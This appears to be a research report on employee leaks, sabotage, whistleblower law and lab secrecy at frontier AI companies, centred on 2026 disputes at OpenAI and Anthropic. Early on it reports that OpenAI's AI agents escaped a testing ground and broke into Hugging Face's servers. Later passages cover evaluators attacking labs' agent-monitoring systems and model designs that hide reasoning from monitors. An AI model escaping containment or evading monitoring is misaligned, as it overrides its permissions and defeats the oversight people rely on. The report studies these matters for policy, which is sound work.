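# Backlash from safety-motivated leaks and sabotage at AI labs

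## What counts as insider action and what counts as backlash

Frontier labs are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Some of their own employees believe that this work endangers the public. These employees can argue inside the company, quit, go to a regulator, leak documents to a journalist, or sabotage the work itself. Whether a leak or sabotage would make AI safer depends heavily on how everyone else reacts. The lab might lock down its information and watch its safety staff more closely. Employers might avoid hiring people who worry about AI, politicians might dismiss the concern as fanaticism, and governments might start to treat labs as military assets. The argument on the other side is that a dramatic act brings scrutiny or buys time.

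The question became a practical one in 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Public warnings and disputed dismissals followed in the autumn.

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's premises, systems or confidential information. A safety-motivated insider action is something an insider does, against the employer's wishes, to reduce the danger from the AI the employer builds.

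### Four kinds of act

The mildest insider action is a public resignation with a warning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

A protected disclosure is a report that whistleblower law shields from retaliation because of its content and its recipient. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained that the company's contracts deterred staff from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. An SEC rule forbids companies from deterring such reports. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) treats the complaint as a sign that AI staff have to raise their concerns through securities law. The complaint was still unresolved when the paper was written,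 so it is a probable example of a protected disclosure.

A leak is the disclosure of confidential information without authorisation and outside those protected channels, such as when an employee sends unpublished test results to a newspaper. Real cases are harder to classify. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that nobody outside knew what information was involved. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The case is an accusation of leaking, and nothing in it establishes a safety motive.

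Sabotage is deliberately damaging or obstructing an employer's work or systems. A hypothetical example is an employee who wrecks part of a training project to delay a model he considers dangerous.

| Act | Legal position in the US | What the employer loses | Who comes under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation with a warning | Generally lawful, unless it breaches a contract | A worker and some reputation | Nobody else, since the person speaks openly |
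| Protected disclosure | The law forbids retaliation if content and recipient qualify | Control over what the authorities know | The person who reported, if the employer finds out |
| Leak | Dismissal, a civil suit and, for trade secrets, possible prosecution | Secrets, which rivals can read too | Everyone who had the information |
| Sabotage | Dismissal, a civil suit, prosecution | Work, time, and confidence in whatever else the person touched | Everyone with access to the damaged system |

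Leaks and sabotage differ from resigning and then speaking out largely in their effect on trust. An employee who resigns first no longer has access to the lab when they speak. A leaker or saboteur uses that access, which gives the employer a reason to doubt everyone else who has it, even though most of them did nothing.

Leaks can also do harm directly, apart from any reaction to them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, warns that publishing details of a model's dangerous capabilities could help hostile states or criminals reproduce them. A report to a government office carries less of that risk.

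### What the law protects

No US federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI employees, though Congress has passed such laws for aviation, nuclear power, mining, food safety and railroads. An AI employee has to fit the concern into a law that Congress wrote for something else. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of securities violations and certain frauds at publicly traded companies. The Dodd-Frank Act covers reports of financial misconduct to federal regulators, but building a dangerous model may involve neither fraud nor financial misconduct. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company breaks its public safety promises, an employee can argue that it misled investors, but if the company never made any promises, the employee can't make that argument.

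Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, so the same test result can be a protected disclosure when it goes to an agency and a leak when it goes to a reporter.

California matters most among the states because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though, in internal tests, it gave highly effective help with making a bioweapon. If a tester alerts the government, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester unless the release broke some law.

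A newer Californian statute, SB 53, probably narrows that gap indirectly. According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the law requires frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. An employee who reports a departure from the plan is therefore reporting a breach of law, which section 1102.5 covers. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can publish a weak one that is hard to breach.

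SB 53 also began with a whistleblower clause. The draft LawAI analysed protected reports about a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing a billion dollars in damage, through one of four specified routes. It also protected reports that the company had made false or misleading statements about managing such a risk. LawAI thought this standard was hard to meet, because a model that gave expert help with conventional explosives would probably fall outside it. This describes the bill, but only the enacted wording binds employers.

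Contracts can deter people from speaking out even where a statute might protect them. In 2024 OpenAI made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing their vested shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but LawAI notes that the law that let the company propose those terms has not changed.

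A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of this gap. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, read it as protecting reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when the company has broken no law, and as voiding contracts that waive this protection. Reports would have to go to government officials or stay inside the company. The bill probably would not protect disclosures to the media or reports of highly speculative future harms. Excluding speculative harms could matter a good deal, since some safety staff worry most about losing control of systems that do not exist yet. The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

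The European Union rules that Delaney and colleagues review place duties on companies. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe to the European AI Office how they use their models, including to build other models, and must guard against insider threats. These duties let a regulator see some of what happens inside a lab. The EU's separate whistleblowing directive and the national laws that implement it govern whether an employee who reports a danger keeps her job.

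These gaps may lead some people to leak. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a structured channel had one existed. One answer doesn't show how common this view is.

### Retaliation and strategic backlash

Retaliation punishes the person who acted, through dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. Strategic backlash is any further reaction that harms the aim of the act. It also harms colleagues whose managers stop sharing information with them, outside evaluators who lose access to a lab's models, and people elsewhere who argue for AI safety and have to answer for a stranger's conduct. An employee can accept the risk of retaliation for herself, but she cannot accept backlash on behalf of these other people, who probably were not asked.

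Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote afterwards about both kinds of harm. He had lost his job, and he feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). In a statement, OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety advocacy and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

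Others besides the employer can react. Co-workers may support a dismissed colleague, or stop talking to anyone who seems similar. Government can open an inquiry into the company or the leaker. Rival labs may tighten their own rules and screen applicants more closely, even though they lost nothing. The public may see the insider as a hero or a crank, and politicians will take note of public opinion.

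Backlash develops in steps: someone acts, others attribute the act to a person and a motive, people react, and the reaction affects safety work. The sequence can stop at any step. If nobody traces a leak, the employer may restrict everyone's access, but it has no particular group to blame. If people trace the leak to a man with a grudge over his bonus, they learn little about AI safety as a cause. Safety advocates in general are harmed mainly when others believe that concern about AI drove the act and that people who share the concern might do the same.

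Backlash can also begin without any insider action, because the suspicion of a leak is enough to prompt a search of phones and a dismissal. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the inquiry that ended in the October 2026 firings began when OpenAI treated a news article about the design of its model Astra as a possible leak. The three researchers deny breaking any rules.

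Outsiders have just as much trouble determining the employer's motive. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation. Backlash is similarly hard to prove, because a company that restricts access after a leak can always say it was going to do so anyway.

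Some measures that look like backlash were already under way before the insider acted. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator", and Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* dates the listing to mid-January at the latest, about three months before news of the Aschenbrenner and Izmailov firings. The two men's alleged leaks may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI did not need their case to start looking for leakers, since it was already hiring someone to do that. Identifying backlash means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the act, which nobody observes directly.

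Not every reaction is harmful. OpenAI backed down over its exit contracts in 2024, which left its staff freer to speak. Tighter security can hinder spies as well as whistleblowers.

### How security specialists describe the insider with a cause

Security professionals use a more negative definition of an insider. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define one as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they list leaking alongside fraud, sabotage, terrorism and espionage. They sort insiders by how deliberate and how covert their conduct is, what access they have, whether an outside power directs them, and whether they turned before or after joining. Most known insiders turned after joining. Under this scheme, a sincere safety leaker would count as deliberate, self-directed and probably covert, whether or not they were right.

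Delaney and colleagues, who write for AI developers and regulators, are more specific about motive. They name "misguided ideological motivations" in the same sentence as personal grievance and espionage for a foreign adversary. The evidence they want companies to report includes background checks for high-risk roles, the number of staff flagged as a concern, and every breach of security rules, malicious or not. Those requests are reasonable if the fear is that a foreign state will steal a model. They also mean that an employee who breaks a disclosure rule for reasons of conscience is recorded alongside possible spies, and the measures that follow need not treat them differently.

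Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company concedes that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made. So labs already had a reason, unrelated to safety activism, to tighten controls on their staff.

It is unclear how well such controls work. Martin and Mercer, who are sympathetic to the profession, concede that many of its established practices rest on limited empirical evidence.

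### What evidence there is

Lawful acts are the best documented, since people who resign or sign open letters want an audience. The public learns of leaks mostly through accusations, and the accuser tends to control the records. OpenAI, for example, says it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

There is even less evidence about sabotage. The chapter on insider threats by Delaney and colleagues treats sabotage as a danger to plan for but cites no instance of an employee committing it at a frontier lab, for safety or any other reason. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the document is a template for risk reports, not a register of incidents, and it recommends that companies send this part to regulators in confidence. A lab that caught a saboteur would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Still, without a confirmed case to study, any estimate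 of the effects of safety-motivated sabotage has to be extrapolated from other fields.

Wilson and colleagues report that ten more Boeing employees came forward with concerns after the death of Joshua Dean, who had blown the whistle at the aircraft maker. This is weak evidence that speaking out at AI labs would encourage others to do the same, or that fears of a chilling effect are overdone. Aviation workers have a dedicated whistleblower statute, a regulator that can investigate safety complaints, and faults that an inspector can find in an aircraft. Most AI staff have none of these. The Boeing employees also reported hazards rather than damaging anything, so their case is little guide to how people respond to sabotage.

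The cases people remember from other fields are also a biased sample, because famous cases over-represent acts that drew a large reaction of some kind. Nobody writes about a quiet leak that changed nothing. Frontier labs also differ from most industries. They are few, staff move between them, and their safety researchers often work with the same outside evaluators, so one person's act may taint colleagues at other companies more easily than it would in a large and scattered industry. If so, cases from elsewhere would understate the backlash at AI labs.

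## Tighter secrecy inside the labs

When a manager at a lab decides whether to share a document with the whole company or only her team, she weighs how much it would help colleagues against the chance that one of them leaks it. A leak makes that chance look larger. Secrecy is probably the most predictable form of strategic backlash because it happens when many managers each become a little more careful about who reads what, even if none of them is vindictive.

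### Who loses access after a leak

Suppose a leaked document would cost the company an amount L, and each reader has a small chance q of leaking it within a year. Each extra reader then costs q × L on average, and the manager should give someone access only if it is worth more than that to her. With invented figures of $50 million for L and one in 10,000 for q, each reader costs $5,000. Access is worth $200,000 for an engineer who can't do his job without the document and $20,000 for a safety researcher who wants to check it for problems, so both get it. Then somebody in the company leaks something, and the manager raises her estimate of q to one in 1,000. Each reader now costs $50,000, so the safety researcher loses access and the engineer keeps his.

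Safety staff in this example lose access because the manager finds them useful but can do without them, not because anyone set out to punish them. The example probably understates the effect. Much of the value of spotting a dangerous flaw goes to people outside the company, and a manager with a deadline has little reason to count it. If the leaker seems to have acted out of fear of AI, q may also rise most for safety staff.

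Safety work also depends on other teams more often than most work does. To find out why a model misbehaved, an investigator may need notes from the team that trained it, logs from the team that deployed it and the security team's file on the incident. Even moderate caution in each team can ruin an investigation that needs all of them. If she depends on five teams, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to share, she has a 59% chance of getting everything she needs. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing, hers falls to 17%.

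External evaluators are in a weaker position because they depend on the lab for access. They also restrict information internally. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality in its own security practices, from public information to material that only a siloed group of its staff may see, and notes that limiting who knows what also reduces the threat from its own insiders. So compartmentalisation isn't in itself a sign that an organisation has something to hide from the public.

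One way to tell the restrictions apart is to ask who would want the information. Rivals would pay a great deal for a lab's model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its architecture (the model's internal design) or its training methods, so restricting access to these protects against theft. A study showing that a product harms its users is useful to journalists and regulators but much less so to rivals, so restricting access to it mainly reduces criticism. At AI labs, much of the information that evaluators most need is useful to both groups, which makes restrictions on it harder to classify.

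### Facebook after Frances Haugen

The fullest record of this kind of reaction comes from social media, so it is only an analogy for AI. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and filed complaints with the SEC. Her case therefore combined a press leak with what was probably a protected disclosure.

The documents came from Facebook's researchers and staff discussions. APH Networks' *Facebook reportedly limiting access to some internal message boards* reports that there were thousands of them, and that they showed Facebook knew about dangers in its products and played them down in public. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) similarly reports that Facebook kept overlooking internal research on the harm its platform did. Isaac's *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021)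 reports that Haugen also planned to accuse Facebook of relaxing its election safeguards too soon after the 2020 vote, which she thought helped people use the platform in the storming of the US Capitol. Facebook prepared a vigorous defence, and its executives later argued that she had cherry-picked the documents.

The leak drew a great deal of attention. Haugen testified to the US Senate that October, and lawmakers of both parties took a renewed interest in holding the company to account. Nieman Lab noted that she had also given evidence to the British Parliament and would go on to tour European capitals. It also noted a running list of about 40 articles from a consortium of news organisations that had the documents. Outsiders could now compare what Facebook told the public with what its researchers had told their bosses. But some weeks after the hearings, the company had made no major changes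 to its products because of the documents.

Facebook changed its internal habits much faster. Its staff used a message system called Workplace, where many discussion groups were open to all employees. Within days of Haugen's Senate testimony, the company told staff it would restrict who could view groups on platform safety and election integrity, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. An engineering director quoted in The Independent said that leaks about "Integrity" work, Facebook's name for this field, had increased in recent months, and that outsiders often took the material out of context.

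Other changes affected the research itself. Ten of the 70 talks that the company had already approved for an internal research summit went through a second, stricter review meant to lower the risk of leaks. Senior leaders slowed the circulation of Integrity research and asked for another review of some reports before colleagues shared them, even in private groups. Managers told some researchers to separate what their data could support from their opinions. Making that distinction is good scientific practice and might have improved the reports. The extra reviews are harder to defend on those grounds, since the company had already approved the talks.

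A competitor could not have done much with a discussion of election misinformation, so these measures did little to prevent theft. Facebook gave other reasons, saying that leaks hurt morale, misrepresented complex subjects and could put employees who worked on sensitive topics at risk. The risk to employees is a fair concern, and such discussions might also teach people who spread misinformation how to avoid detection. But the director's explanation centred on the complaint that leaks misrepresented complex subjects, which is an objection to criticism.

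The people who lost access did the work most like Haugen's. Facebook first restricted the discussions of its integrity staff, its nearest equivalent to safety staff at an AI lab. An employee on another team who might have noticed that her own product was making an election problem worse could no longer read about the problem unless someone gave her access.

It is less clear that Haugen caused all this. IT World Canada's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* reports that Facebook said the closure of the groups had been in the works for months. If so, the planning began well before she testified and perhaps before the first article appeared. This suggests that Facebook would have closed the groups without Haugen, but not that it would have closed them without any leaks, since the director's memo gave a run of earlier leaks as the reason. The leaks as a whole were probably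 the main reason for the decision, with Haugen affecting the timing and making the closure easier to justify to staff.

### What AI labs had already locked down

Labs had strong reasons for secrecy before anyone leaked the design of Astra. In spring 2025 Anthropic announced several clearance levels for employees, role-based permissions, training on "insider risk" and sweeps of its offices for hidden listening devices. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* places the announcement in the context of growing competition, including from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The controls look like defences against spies and rivals, and the announcement doesn't link them to a safety-motivated leak. As part of the same package, Anthropic promised to reward staff for reporting risks internally, which gave worried employees another way to raise concerns.

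Labs were also publishing less about safety by then. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticizes Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and testing. The rush to release products explains both omissions at least as well as fear of leaks does. Any claim that a later leak made safety reporting worse has to account for this earlier decline.

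Outside evaluators, however, gained more access. METR lists an October 2025 review of Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models might sabotage work. In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In October 2026, about seven weeks after the article on Astra's design, it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. This record suggests that leaks do not simply close labs to outsiders.

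The Hugging Face break-in probably accounts for some of the later access, because it gave labs a reason to show that someone independent was watching them. Independent review was also one of the measures in the White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026. Leaks may still harm evaluators, who might have received even more access without the Astra story. But political pressure for openness can evidently outweigh a lab's wish for secrecy, at least for a few trusted organisations.

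AI labs would probably have adopted most of their controls against theft, such as locking up model weights, even without safety-motivated leaks, because they have billions of dollars of research to protect. Such leaks probably do more to tighten restrictions on internal debate, test results and contact with outsiders, where the commercial case for secrecy is weaker and managers have more discretion.

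### What Anthropic keeps from METR

The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October 2026 involved no leak, but it shows what a lab still withholds when it is trying to be unusually open. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees get company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

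Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report, which at least lets readers know where the gaps are.

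Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic excludes architecture because it considers the risk of a leak high, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The exclusion is weak evidence of backlash from The Information's story on Astra. The tech news site published the story about six weeks before the agreement, which suggests a link, but Anthropic didn't name it as a reason, and a lab would guard its architecture in any year.

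The exclusion weakens safety work, whatever its cause. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some new designs could let a model reason longer while writing down less. The researchers OpenAI fired in October had argued internally against such designs. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may still notice that a model's written steps have become shorter or less informative, but will find it harder to explain why, or to warn about a design before the lab has trained a model with it.

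Labs have grounds to worry that secrets could leak through evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

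These protections can also interfere with the evaluation. Staff are likely to be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is present, which is presumably one reason METR asked for private interviews. The rule against working at two labs would stop a researcher from carrying secrets between them, but also from noticing a problem that both labs share. On 5 October, according to the same report, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had eased. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

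### How much redaction costs

METR's published reviews give some idea of how the harm from secrecy has grown. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) compared the public version with the unredacted one and judged the redactions justified on balance. A year later, in a project that was separate from the October agreement and began before it, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to tell readers when those depended on information withheld from them.

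KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and thought the public version understated the acceleration, so people who read only the public version would have been less worried than the evidence warranted.

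Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He made a serious case that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risk METR was worried about. Both reasons favour redaction, so an outsider can't tell which one decided the matter. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss greater because other researchers might have read it differently.

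An employee who published the redacted evidence would let outsiders check METR's estimate, but would also give the roadmap to every other lab. Because the headline finding was already public, the leak would mostly add information that helps competitors.

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face investigation shows a different drawback of secrecy. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak had worried internally that METR would get too little access.

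METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators depend on these invitations. If one of their own staff leaked information, developers would be less likely to invite them again, and evaluators would become more cautious even in reports that had nothing to do with the leak.

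### Assange's case for making an organisation secretive

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, saw provoking tighter secrecy as a reason to leak. In his 2006 essay "Conspiracy as Governance", he described an authoritarian government as a network of people who share information, plan together and hide their plans because the public would resist them. He argued that the network's power depends on the links between its members, so an opponent can weaken it by cutting links or reducing the information passing through them.

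He explained the role of leaks more directly in a short companion piece the same month. Leaks, he argued, make leaders afraid of their subordinates. To protect themselves, leaders write less down and tell fewer people, so the organisation understands the world less well and acts less effectively. He called this loss a "secrecy tax". It is higher for unjust organisations because they have more to hide, and over time they should lose ground to open ones. On this view, a leak can succeed even if the public is indifferent to what it reveals.

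WikiLeaks later provided a partial test. In November 2010 it began publishing from a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables, which an army intelligence analyst had copied from a shared database. The State Department responded by disconnecting the database from the classified military network the analyst had used to reach it. Assange had predicted this kind of restriction, and it had a drawback, because the government had opened the database widely after the attacks of September 2001 so that agencies would share what they knew. But diplomats still wrote cables and their superiors still read them. The readers who lost access were mostly in other parts of government and had used the cables as helpful background.

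We would also expect this from the example of the manager and her document, and it is the main problem with applying Assange's argument to a lab. He assumed that secrecy would damage the organisation's ability to do what its critics object to. But managers choose which links to cut, and they will try to keep the ones their main work depends on, which in a lab are the links among the people who build the models. Cutting the links to safety staff in other teams and to outside evaluators disrupts that work less.

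Secrecy slows capability work somewhat. Researchers who can't see each other's results repeat experiments, miss useful ideas and take longer to find mistakes. Anthropic still roughly doubled its pace in a year with clearance levels and heavy redactions, but perhaps its pace would have risen even more if the lab had been open. METR believed much of the increase came from AI itself. If so, limiting communication between researchers may matter less as models do more of the research, because fewer people will need to know a team's secrets.

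Assange also wrote about a single network facing the public, whereas labs compete with one another. Tighter secrecy at one lab makes its methods harder for the others to copy, which probably slows the industry as a whole, a benefit for those who want slower AI development. But the leak that prompted the secrecy works against that slowdown, because even an inaccurate leak about a design can make competitors think the design is worth trying. When The Information published its story on Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the reporting confused, but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

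His claim that unjust organisations bear a heavier secrecy tax also doesn't apply well to AI labs. A lab's secrecy tax depends largely on how valuable its secrets are to others, and a careful lab with an excellent architecture has as much to protect as a reckless one. Facebook's Integrity research fits his theory better, because it was embarrassing and of little use to competitors. Yet restricting it mostly burdened the employees who were trying to reduce the harm.

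Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows capability work and safety work at the same lab, so any comparison has to be inferred from who loses access. On that basis, safety work seems to lose more. The exception would be a leak that frightened a lab into splitting up its core model-building teams, but that would badly hurt the company and would probably cut off safety staff first.

Some of the lost communication comes from fear rather than from any rule. Korbak says former colleagues at OpenAI told him after the October firings that they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and his account is second-hand. But an employee who fears being fired for a permitted conversation will probably avoid it, even if her access to documents hasn't changed.

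## Surveillance and dismissal of safety staff

The colleagues who told Korbak they were afraid had just seen how OpenAI looks for a leaker. Its inquiry into the Astra story ended in October 2026, when the company dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three deny leaking anything. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling sensitive information, a broader charge than leaking the story. The case therefore shows how severely a lab can react to a suspected leak, but not how it would react to a proven one.

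### From the Astra story to the dismissals

The Information claimed in a story on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

Safety researchers had been arguing about such designs all summer, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by Mint. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel at OpenAI whose two dozen members included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

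Korbak knew Greenblatt through different work, as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. They communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically after a set time. By their own accounts, both Balesni and Korbak had approved reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators would soon suspect.

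Within weeks of the story, an OpenAI official announced a leak inquiry to staff. The company's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had switched on disappearing messages.

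About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October, the day The Wall Street Journal broke the news, but other accounts say only that they happened that week. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information or to reporters elsewhere.

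### What each side says

OpenAI first said that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October its research leaders published a longer reply, which said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as well as a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything the researchers had discussed in public. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. They also praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

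Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described to reporters a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said publicly what the other violations were.

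The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of the reasons in writing. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property.

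Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and the executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI's only remaining explanation for firing her is the general charge of misconduct.

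Korbak, Wang and Balesni give the fullest defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to three of the company's safety oversight bodies. They argue that they had no motive to leak the Astra story because it undermined their own work. They were trying to get rival labs to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, and news that OpenAI might already have built one makes such an agreement harder to reach. Pachocki's fear that the story would start a race supports their argument, but the argument isn't conclusive, since someone who leaks in alarm may misjudge the effect.

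The argument about motive also doesn't answer OpenAI's public charge, because someone can break a rule about handling information without talking to a newspaper. The researchers respond to that charge by saying that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. OpenAI calls those policies clear. The dispute depends largely on which description is right, and an outsider can't settle it because OpenAI has published neither the rules as they stood in August nor the findings of its inquiry. The company may have good reasons for withholding them, including the privacy of the people involved, but withholding them would also help a company with a weak case.

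Balesni raised a less sinister possibility on X after The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction appeared, writing that part of him hoped it had been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a hard summer. Even if that is what happened, the effect on colleagues might be much the same, because they respond to what they think gets people fired, and three people who worked on safety had just lost their jobs for reasons nobody would explain.

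### What happened next

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reacted to the first report by saying that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. "Whistleblower" is a political description here, because the conduct in dispute is contact with outside researchers, which US whistleblower law mostly doesn't protect.

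The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. METR employed Greenblatt by then, so OpenAI had either stopped suspecting him or thought the terms were strict enough.

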